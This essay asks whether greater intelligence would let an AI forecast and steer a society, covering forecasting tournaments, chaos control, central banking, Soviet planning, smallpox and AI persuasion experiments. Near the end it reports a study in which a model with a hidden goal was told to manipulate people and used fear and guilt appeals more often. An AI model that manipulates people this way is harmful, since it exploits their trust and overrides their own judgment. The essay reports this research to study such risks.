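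But Wall Street's earnings estimates are easier to beat than they seem, because analysts tend to guess low. Roughly three-quarters of large American companies report higher earnings than analysts expected, so a forecaster could beat many of the estimates just by raising them slightly. That would be useful, but it would show a bias in published estimates rather than a limit on what people can predict. Where forecasters have less reason to guess low, AI has not always had an advantage. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that a machine-learning model at the Czech central bank had an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists.

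### How much better a forecaster could be

Alexander's estimates on Astral Codex Ten of the ceiling use a scale adapted from Metaculus, on which an average person scores about 0 and perfect foresight about 100. Professional forecasters score 35, and he put the best AI forecasters of mid-2026 at about 30. Each estimate assumes that AI will improve on the best people by the same amount as one of three earlier advances.

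| Earlier advance | Highest possible score | Average forecast for an event that will happen, when the market stands at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple statistical model to a prediction market | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary professionals to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best engines | 85 | 62% |

Chess engines can now give a top player a head start worth about 2.4 pawns and still win. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. By analogy, he supposes that the best human forecasters are below the ceiling by three times the difference between Samotsvety and ordinary professionals.

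Two of the three estimates therefore depend on how good Samotsvety is. Alexander mostly uses a score of 50, based on the team's own account of its record, but one reviewer thought 40 was more realistic in ordinary conditions. With a starting score of 40, the same reasoning lowers the ceiling from 65 to 45 for the second comparison and from 85 to 55 for the third. No evidence from forecasting supports the assumption that the next advance will resemble any of the three comparisons. The estimates are useful mainly because they turn a vague dispute about limits into numbers that can be checked against later results.

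An average forecast of 54% for events that the market puts at 50% looks like a negligible gain, but the average hides larger differences between questions. Suppose that a well-calibrated AI divides these questions into two equal groups, and gives 64% to the events in one and 36% to those in the other. Of the events that happen, 64% will come from the first group, so the AI's average forecast for them is

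0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

To give the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 62%, the AI would have to assign 74% to one group of questions and 26% to the other. Its Brier score on these questions would then be 0.19, nearly a quarter lower than the market's 0.25. With an average of 54%, its score would be only 8% lower.

Even the AI with the smaller advantage could win 64% of even-odds bets on these questions. In the earlier gambler's ruin example, a player who won 51% of bets usually took everything from an equally rich opponent. The AI would have a much stronger advantage than that player if it could place many independent bets before prices moved. For a single decision, a better forecast is valuable only if it changes what someone does. A company that would launch a product whether the forecast was 50% or 64% would gain nothing from the better forecast.

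Alexander thinks the estimates also leave out some benefits. A better forecaster might notice dangers nobody had thought to ask about, such as a new pandemic, and might design better policies as well as predict their results.

### Whether progress will stop here

AI systems would draw level with people whether they were about to level off or to pull far ahead, so the results up to late 2026 fit both possibilities. Between spring and summer the bot team's score against the professionals rose by about one point, which is small enough to be chance. The samples are too small to rule out either a halt or continued rapid progress. In July Alexander expected the answer to start becoming clear within a year and to be decisive within two.

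If AI forecasters levelled off near the human level, that would not prove that people had reached the limit of prediction. AI forecasters depend heavily on market prices and on analysis written by people, so they might stall because they had run out of good material to combine. De Neufville sees signs that they have room to improve. They cannot read some web pages, are sometimes too confident, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He thinks the first problem will be fairly easy to fix and the others harder.

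The spring tournament offers another sign that some error is still reducible. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If both teams had already been making the best possible forecasts from the same information, they would have given the same probabilities. Averaging two forecasts p and q has a squared error that is lower than their average squared error by

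(p − q)² / 4

If one team forecasts 60% and the other 50%, averaging their forecasts gives a Brier score 0.0025 lower (better) than the average of their separate scores. This proves that they could do better, but an improvement that small is compatible with the maximum possible accuracy being only slightly above that of both teams.

People also forecast better with AI's help, so the human standard rises. In an experiment with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that help from an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* favours combining people and AI over choosing between them. But if the best human forecasters increasingly rely on AI, a tie between them and the bots will become weaker evidence of what people can do alone.

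### Years ahead and unfamiliar questions

The tournaments test only short-range forecasting. The questions in Metaculus's spring season concerned events between January and May 2026, so no forecast reached more than about four months ahead. ForecastBench collects forecasts of its data series for up to eight dates, the last ten years away. But it began in 2024, so the ten-year forecasts cannot be scored until 2034, and the headline index pools the shorter-range ones. Parity on that index therefore does not establish that AI and human forecasts lose accuracy at the same rate as the horizon lengthens.

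Researchers cannot easily save time by testing today's AI on old questions, because its training text includes the results and telling it to ignore them is unreliable. A model trained only on text from before 2016 could be tested fairly on ten-year forecasts for 2026, but it would have much less text to learn from, so the test might underrate current systems.

It is also unclear how far to trust AI forecasters on questions unlike those they have been tested on. Alexander asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI development, with checks on what data centres are doing. One gave a probability of 1% and the other 2.2%. He did not accept these forecasts, partly because he thought the systems had not been tested on events like this. He admits that this is awkward, because he urges other people to trust AI forecasters.

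Forecasts of AI progress give him some support. In early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and AI solved one in September. One in twenty events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 5% should happen, so a single miss proves little, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Matching human forecasters does not help where AI forecasters make the same errors.

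### Forecasting what an action would do

Anyone who wants to steer a society needs to know what would happen if they acted. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they only partly understood the questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters but would improve gradually. The institute expected results from a new test within a few months.

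Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead a planner. Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election, and that the winner has no effect on it:

| Economy before the election | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |

The correct forecast of a bad economy is then 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. The forecasts differ because a bad economy helps elect Democrats, but a reader could easily conclude that electing Democrats harms the economy. To find the election's effect, a forecaster has to compare cases in which the economy started out the same, and in this example the difference then disappears.

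Real elections have many such background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people to forecast one by one, but an AI can do it with some extra computation. At least one company already tries something like this. Alexander knows of no study of how well it works, and such a study would be hard to do because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner.

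The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. They can save a game, change one thing and replay it from that point many times to find the true effect of the change and the range of results it could have had. They can then measure how much less accurate an AI is at conditional and causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. As Alexander suggests, the gap may be similar in the real world, even though real events are harder to predict. But the game has fixed rules and a complete record of every past move, which a government deciding whether to raise a tax does not have.

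## Whether feedback can replace foresight in steering a society

A government that cannot forecast the effects of a new tax can start with a low rate, watch the results and adjust. Engineers call this feedback control, and it requires repeated observation and correction but no long-range forecast. If it works on societies, being unable to predict them far ahead is a much smaller obstacle to steering them.

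### Holding a chaotic system steady

Feedback works even on systems that are chaotic in the strict sense. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating patterns it could follow forever, but the slightest error throws it off them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* how to keep a system on one of these patterns. The controller waits until the system passes close to the chosen pattern, then makes a tiny change to some adjustable setting each cycle.

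The logistic map is a simple example. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies the rule

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

where r is the adjustable setting. At r = 3.9 the sequence is chaotic, but if x is exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744, the rule returns the same number. The slope of the rule at that point is 2 − r = −1.9, so a small error e becomes about −1.9e at the next step, nearly twice as large and on the other side.

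Changing r also moves the next x. Near 0.744, raising r by a small amount d adds about 0.19d, so

next error ≈ −1.9e + 0.19d

and a change of d = 10e cancels the error. If the controller can change r by at most 0.1, this works once x is within 0.01 of the target.

| Step | Error if r stays at 3.9 | Error with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.019 | −0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.035 | −0.00001 |
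| 3 | −0.072 | almost 0 |
| 5 | −0.275 | almost 0 |

The controller first has to wait for x to come close enough, which usually takes dozens of steps. Ott and colleagues found that the wait grows as the permitted corrections shrink. Random noise can also knock the system away from the pattern, which restarts the wait. But the method does not require the system's equations, because the controller can estimate the slope and the effect of the setting from past behaviour. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system between two patterns at will.

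Ott and colleagues regard chaos as an advantage because small corrections can move a chaotic system between very different patterns, whereas they would barely change a non-chaotic system. However, the controller can choose only among patterns the system already contains, so the method can't help someone who wants a society to do something it has never done.

### How much a controller has to observe

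The data-rate theorem gives the least information a controller needs. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) extends the theorem to chaotic systems. One bit halves the range in which x could lie, so if errors grow by a factor of *a* at each step, the controller needs at least log₂ *a* bits per step. For the logistic map at x = 0.744, that is log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93 bits.

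Forecasting from near the same point without correcting anything requires about 0.93 extra bits of initial precision for each step ahead. Over 100 steps, both tasks take about 93 bits. But the forecaster needs them all at the start, which requires a measurement nearly 10²⁸ times finer, while the controller can collect them from 100 crude observations. The exponential difficulty of long-range prediction therefore applies to an agent that cannot take new measurements along the way.

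One bit per step is enough even with random shocks. Suppose that the error lies somewhere between −C and C, and that each step adds a shock of at most B. The bit tells the controller which half of the range the error is in, and the controller corrects as if the error were in the middle of that half. The remaining uncertainty is C/2, which then grows by a factor of a, so

next C = (a/2) · C + B

When a is below 2, this settles at B / (1 − a/2). Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that one bit also suffices when the shocks have no maximum size, as long as very large ones are rare enough. The controller then has to check occasionally whether the error has left the expected range.

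More bits allow finer corrections. For a = 1.9, the formula gives:

| Bits observed per step | Largest lasting error, in multiples of the largest shock |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

Feedback therefore also has steeply diminishing returns. Better observation helps a lot when the controller can barely correct errors as fast as they grow, but hardly at all once it can correct them much faster. Even perfect observation leaves an error as large as one shock, because the controller cannot correct a shock before it arrives.

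A clever controller also cannot make up for sensors that supply too little information. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the observations must carry information at least as fast as the system's errors grow, however the controller uses them.

A controller with a less exact goal needs less information. Kawan studied controllers that only have to keep a system within some region, and found that the minimum information they need is lower when some of the instability stays inside the region. If the chaotic motion never leaves the region on its own, the controller may need no information at all. By analogy, a government that only wants to avoid hyperinflation can monitor the economy much less closely than one that wants prices to rise by exactly 2% a year.

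### Acting on old news

These results assume that the controller sees the present state and can act on it at once. Suppose instead that its observations are perfect but d steps old. The shocks since then have been growing uncorrected, so the error can reach

B · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵈ)

With a = 1.9, errors can reach 6.5 times the largest shock when the delay is two steps, 51 times when it is five, and about 1,300 times when it is ten. The difficulty again grows exponentially, but with the length of the delay instead of how far away the goal is.

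Some systems change faster than their controller can measure them and respond. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, handled this delay by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. Each correction therefore relies on a short forecast, which cannot include shocks that arrive in the meantime.

Control of this kind needs four things:

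- timely observation
- a model of how the system responds near its present state
- levers that act before errors grow too large
- further chances to correct.

Societies provide all four in some cases and hardly any in others.

### Inflation and slow levers

Central banks come closest to steering a society by feedback. In 1990 New Zealand became the first country to adopt a formal inflation target, and dozens have followed. The central bank raises interest rates when it expects inflation to exceed the target and lowers them when it expects inflation to fall short. A change in rates typically takes one to two years to have its full effect on prices.

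A lag like this can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. Suppose that inflation is one point above target and would stay there if left alone. Each quarter the bank orders a cut in inflation equal to the current gap, but every cut takes three quarters to arrive. The gap then runs 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the swings keep widening. If the bank also counts the cuts already on their way, it orders only one cut, and the gap runs 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The economist Lars Svensson argued in 1997 that inflation targeting amounts to targeting the bank's own inflation forecast. The bank has to forecast about as far ahead as its policy takes to work, which is a couple of years, not decades.

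Feedback can let policymakers start correcting a bad forecast before the damage becomes permanent, as the US Federal Reserve did after misjudging the inflation of 2021. It at first expected the inflation to pass quickly, and did not raise interest rates until March 2022, when prices had risen by almost 8% in a year. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022 and was back to about 3% a year later. Economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to higher rates and how much to recovering supplies of goods and energy.

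Poor observation can also undermine feedback. Athanasios Orphanides showed that in the 1970s the Federal Reserve relied on estimates of the economy's spare capacity that later proved far too high, which helps to explain why it let inflation rise. The benefits of formal inflation targets are also uncertain. In 2003, Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared 20 rich countries and found that those with targets had improved no more than the others, after accounting for their worse inflation at the start. Central banks without formal targets were also correcting their course, so the comparison casts doubt on one method of feedback rather than on feedback in general.

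### When people anticipate the controller

In the logistic map, the slope at 0.744 stays at −1.9 whatever the controller has done before, but Lucas warned that an economy's slopes can shift because they depend on what people expect the government to do.

Take an invented economy in which

unemployment = 5% − ½ · (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy where everyone expects 2% inflation, every two extra points of inflation have come with one point less unemployment. A government that trusts this pattern raises inflation to 6%, and unemployment falls from 5% to 3%. But workers and firms come to expect 6% inflation and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment then returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%, and the government would need 10% inflation to bring unemployment back down to 3%. In the United States, inflation was about 5.5% and unemployment 3.5% in 1969. In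 1975, after an oil shock had made matters worse, they were about 9% and 8.5%.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and know, since this changes less than their habits do. He also thought economists could predict the effects of a stable, publicly announced rule much better than those of improvised measures. A controller can therefore keep its local model accurate partly by acting predictably, but this limits how cleverly it can act.

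In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott imagined a government that would prefer nobody to build on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, its best response is to protect their houses with dams. People foresee this, so they build. Better prediction would not help the government, because it already understands the situation perfectly and makes the best choice at every step. It would get a better result if it committed in advance never to build dams and people believed it.

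### Planners and their reports

In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed running a socialist economy by feedback. The planners would raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up, so they would not need to know everyone's wants in advance. Friedrich Hayek replied to such proposals in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), arguing that much of the knowledge an economy uses is scattered and fleeting, like a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half-empty, and never reaches a central office. Market prices let people use such knowledge without reporting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, even if few of them know the cause.

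Soviet planners mostly set quantities instead. Their central agency, Gosplan, balanced supply and demand for about 2,000 groups of goods, though the economy made millions of different products. Its information came largely from the managers whose performance it was judging. The economist Alec Nove noted that sheet glass came out too heavy when the plan measured it in tonnes. Managers who beat their target could expect a higher one the next year, so they concealed what their factories could do. Adjusting targets in response to results therefore made the planners' information less reliable.

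Soviet planning had some successes. The economy grew quickly in the 1950s, and planners did well when they had one clear aim and could inspect the result, as with rockets. In the 1960s Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second. But the answers would be right only if the figures were reported honestly, and computing power alone does not ensure that.

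In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how governments simplify what they govern so that officials can count it. German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to measure and fell. The first generation of trees grew very well, so a forester who checked timber yields every year would have seen decades of success. The harm to the soil became clear only with the second generation, roughly a century after the first planting.

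According to Scott, the worst disasters occur when an authoritarian state imposes a sweeping plan on people too weak to resist it. In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Scott advises planners to take small steps, prefer reversible ones and expect surprises, which amounts to keeping feedback possible. He chose his cases to illustrate failure, so they do not show how often large plans go wrong.

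### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox shows that feedback can achieve a great deal when its requirements are met. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population wherever the disease was common. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, William Foege and his colleagues had too little vaccine for that, so they searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. This stopped the local outbreak, and the method became central to the campaign. If each patient would otherwise infect five others, vaccinators have to protect more than four of the five for the outbreak to shrink. They do not need to predict where the next outbreak will start, as long as they find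 it soon.

Smallpox was unusually easy to control through feedback. The rash made cases visible, infected people took about twelve days to fall ill, and vaccination within a few days of exposure usually still worked. One dose gave years of protection, and the virus had no animal host. If a team missed a case, it could find the people infected from it two or three weeks later. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign, so it faced little organised opposition.

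The World Health Organization's earlier campaign against malaria, from 1955 to 1969, failed to eradicate it worldwide. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT, and in some regions the parasite evolved resistance to the main drug. Both adapted faster than the campaign did, without any intelligence.

The smallpox campaign is also evidence that feedback can move a system to a new state as well as hold it in its current one. The campaign set out to eradicate the disease within ten years and finished less than a year late. Its planners needed foresight to see that eradication was possible, but very little to decide where to send a team the following week.

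### When a long-range forecast is worth having

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, asked how much forecasts of different lengths are worth to someone who can keep adjusting. In their model, a decision-maker sets a number X, such as a firm's output, and the best value of X changes unpredictably over time. The loss at each step is

½ · (X − best value)² + ½ · α · (change in X)²

A larger α means a larger penalty for adjusting. The penalty depends on the square of the change, so one sudden jump is penalized more than several small moves of the same total size. This gives the decision-maker a reason to look ahead. Each period, the decision-maker receives new forecasts for every future step.

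The best choice is a weighted average of the previous X and the forecasts, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step further ahead. Suppose that α is 3, which makes adjustment so costly that X follows only about a tenth of the variation in conditions, and that losses count 5% less with each step into the future. The formula then gives these weights:

| What the decision depends on | Weight |
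|---|---|
| The previous choice | 58% |
| Conditions now | 19% |
| One step ahead | 11% |
| Two steps ahead | 6% |
| Ten steps ahead | 0.05% |

In a 2018 draft, Millner and Heyen also let the decision-maker divide a fixed amount of accuracy among forecasts of different lengths. Most went to forecasts one to four steps ahead, and very little to those beyond ten, even when adjustment was very costly. An accurate short-range forecast can correct an earlier mistake about the same event, so it replaces much of what a long-range forecast would provide.

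A step in this model is the time between forecast updates, perhaps a day for weather and a quarter for inflation. Four steps could therefore mean four days for a weather forecast or four years for a plan reviewed once a year.

Long-range forecasts are more useful when a decision cannot be changed. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a research summary from the American Economic Association, gives the example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot replace it if the weather turns bad. The same applies to choosing where to build a dam or whether to start a war.

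Two of the model's assumptions matter for steering a society. The first is that the decision-maker is too small to affect the changing conditions, so Millner and Heyen think the model suits a town's efforts to adapt to climate change better than global efforts to limit it. A government or an AI that can steer a whole society is large enough to affect those conditions. The second is that mistakes do the same harm in good times and bad and are never fatal, whereas a failed bid for power might be.

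### AI in charge of simulated societies

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can use feedback to steer a society, but only in simulations. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) gave GPT-5 nano, a small language model, the role of mayor in a simulated city of one million people. Each week for a simulated year, the model received the number of new cases and set how far to restrict businesses.

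Without added guidance, the model mostly responded after cases had risen. When its prompt included a paragraph explaining how infections, restrictions and public caution affect one another, it acted earlier, and cases over the year fell by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten copies made results worse without this explanation. With the explanation, averaging cut cases by half in a city where people ignored the disease unless the government acted, and by a third in one where people became cautious on their own.

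A better understanding of the system therefore improved control without a long-range forecast. But the main measure of success was the number of cases, and economic harm was not measured, so a mayor would have scored very well by closing everything. The test also gave the model perfect case counts and left out courts, elections and protests.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on running a simulated start-up for a year. The models had to choose contracts, manage employees and deal with hostile clients, and early mistakes could compound. Only three models consistently ended with more than the $200,000 they started with. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with an average of $1.27 million. Such a large difference between models suggests that there was still plenty of room to improve at this kind of work in early 2026. The published comparison includes only AI models,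 so it doesn't show how much room there is to improve on human performance.

Delayed effects are hard for AI to learn from. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, designed a way to train a language model to set interest rates and spending inside six standard models of an economy. Acting does harm at once and brings benefits several quarters later, so training can teach the system that doing nothing is safest. They saw the problem even without a language model. In a simulated recession, a small interest-rate cut worsened the short-term score from 216 to 219, and a larger one worsened it to 248, although such cuts might well help later.

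Other simulations include artificial people. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets taxes for 100 workers, who are also simulated by a language model. The paper reports that the resulting tax rates came close to the best rates according to economic theory. This result applies to real taxpayers only as far as the simulated ones behave like them. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) finds that simulated people are less averse to losses than real people and care more about immediate rewards, and both differences would affect how people respond to a tax.

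There is some evidence from real economies about short-range forecasting, which a central bank needs because its policies take effect slowly. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared 118,400 AI forecasts of the euro area's economy with those from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, and found the two about equally accurate. An AI central banker of that generation would have had little advantage in forecasting inflation.

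### What greater intelligence would change

Faster thinking helps when decisions are the slowest part of the feedback loop. An AI could respond to a cyberattack or a bank run in seconds, before a committee could meet. Its speed would help much less in setting interest rates. If the whole delay is eighteen months and the committee meets every six weeks, instant decisions would shorten the delay by less than a tenth. An AI might find a faster tool, such as direct payments to households, but it would still have to wait for people to spend the money and for firms to change their prices.

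AI could greatly improve monitoring. Gosplan had to trust factory managers, whereas an AI with access to payment records, satellite images and sensors could check much of what they reported. Better monitoring would weaken Hayek's argument wherever the relevant knowledge leaves a trace in data. It would help less with knowledge that people have never put into words, or with choices they have not yet made. People who know what an AI measures also have a reason to change what it detects, as Soviet managers did.

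Better models would help an AI notice that corrections already under way are enough, or that a thriving forest is ruining its soil. The epidemic experiment suggests that even a short explanation can make a large difference to a weak controller. But often the only way to learn how a system responds is to try something and wait. However carefully foresters thought, they could not observe the second generation of spruce until the first had grown, though a better understanding of soil might have made the experiment unnecessary.

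Opposition is harder to overcome because it undermines several requirements for feedback control at once. Opponents can hide information, block the controller's interventions or change their behaviour as soon as the controller has learned to predict it, and they may have AI to help them.

An agent cannot use feedback to correct an irreversible step. It can delay the step, try it on a small scale first or look for a route that avoids it, and a more intelligent agent would probably do all three better. A government can try a tax in one city and repeal it if it fails, but some steps, such as starting a nuclear war, allow no small-scale trial.

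## Whether greater ability brings more influence over people and organisations

An agent that steers a society by feedback usually needs other people to carry out its corrections. A central bank can change interest rates by itself, but most leaders have to win over voters, employees or allies. If greater ability brought much more of this influence, powerful people should be unusually able, and AI systems that beat people on tests should also be good at persuading people and running businesses.

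### How able leaders are

Barak and Edelman support their doubts about long-range strategy with data that Dal Bó and colleagues took from the Swedish army's entrance tests. The table shows how far the average man in each occupation scored above the general average, in standard deviations. About 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above average.

| Occupation | Test score above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
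|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman expect AI's main advantage to be processing a lot of information quickly, a skill that intelligence tests roughly measure in people. They argue that if this skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Leaders actually score lower than doctors.

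But the average score of people who become leaders does not measure how much better a leader would do with more ability. Suppose that suitability for leadership depends on test ability and on unrelated factors such as energy, charm and connections, and that each standard deviation of ability adds a quarter of a standard deviation to suitability, without limit. If the most suitable person in every thousand becomes a leader, leaders will average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only about 0.84 in ability. The returns to ability in this example never diminish, yet the leaders' average ability is almost exactly that of the Swedish chief executives of large firms.

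The example also gives Barak and Edelman some support. Someone ten standard deviations above average in ability, but average in everything else, would be only 2.5 standard deviations above average in suitability and so less suitable than a typical leader. The Swedish data therefore fit the view that tested ability is a modest part of what makes a leader. But they cannot show whether its benefits shrink as it increases, and an AI need not be average in everything else.

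Occupations also select people in different ways. Doctors' high scores partly reflect the entrance requirements of medical school. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm. This may be because ability is more useful in a large firm, or because able people are better at getting promoted.

Barak and Edelman accept in a footnote that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but find this implausible because companies already pay so much for the job. This argument works only if boards can tell who would do well. But elsewhere in the essay, they doubt that anyone can measure a talent for leadership, and point out that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT.

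Researchers would have to assign leaders to companies at random to measure what extra ability adds. Nobody does this with chief executives, but they can assign persuaders to audiences at random.

### Persuading one person

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that superior intelligence would help much with manipulation. They compare it to trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy, where greater intelligence is of little use. The comparison is weak because adults, unlike dogs, can follow an argument, so a better argument may have more effect on them.

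In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. They stress self-interest because many persuasion tests ask people to give up little or nothing. In one test, participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any manipulation.

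Most experiments on AI persuasion measure political attitudes. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and researchers compare those exposed to a persuasive AI with a control group. For single written messages, the gains in persuasiveness from using larger models soon became small. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Each tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points, but some models were about as persuasive as the leading ones at less than a twentieth of the size. Larger models did better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that argued for the assigned side. The leading models already did this perfectly, so there was little left to gain from making models larger.

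*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 AI models discussed 707 issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single message. Training a model with ten times the computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, and a hundred times the power added about 3.2 points. The prediction horizon grows in the same way, by a fixed amount for each tenfold gain in precision.

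Methods other than adding computing power also made models more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade best. With those predictions, a small free model that can run on a laptop was as persuasive as one of the GPT-4o versions. Tailoring arguments to the listener, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

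These experiments did not compare AI with skilled people, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI.

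| Persuader | Average shift in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then used more facts, but their persuasiveness did not clearly improve. None of the 275 people in the first two studies reliably did better than the AI's average.

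The AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The AI's success therefore does not show that it reasoned or understood people better than the debaters did.

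Still, the result refutes the broader claim that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. The experiment did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction, because it did not ask people to act against their interests. It also gave the human experts no tools. They could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. A team allowed to do both might have narrowed the gap.

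### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change people's minds, but it was the worst of eight ways to get them to sign.

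The AI won signatures mainly by getting people who already supported the cause to act on their views, which is nearly the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. An agent that could do this on a large scale might still have considerable political influence, because many people hold opinions they never act on.

The professional canvassers also competed with AI at raising money. Their firm had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children in earlier years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21 pence. The AI's lead was much larger here than in changing attitudes, but the donations were the same kind of small, harmless sacrifice that Narayanan and Kapoor consider uninformative.

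Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came slightly closer to testing self-interest. It studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured the same choice. In the financial task, the AI was better than the cards at changing how people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. People who had talked to it were also more likely to stake a bonus of about a dollar on their choice. In the health task, it was no better than the cards at getting people to give up a bonus for a food supplement.

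Instructing the model to manipulate people did not always make it more effective. In conversations about public policy, the instruction raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, from 9% to 30%, but the model changed no more minds. Participants knew that one fund was riskier and that one sleep supplement was more likely to have side effects, but they risked only losing part of a small bonus or feeling groggy the next morning. No one has tested whether AI can talk people into a serious sacrifice that they would otherwise refuse, partly because such an experiment would be unethical.

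### From one conversation to a whole society

Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to people they had surveyed five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to charity.

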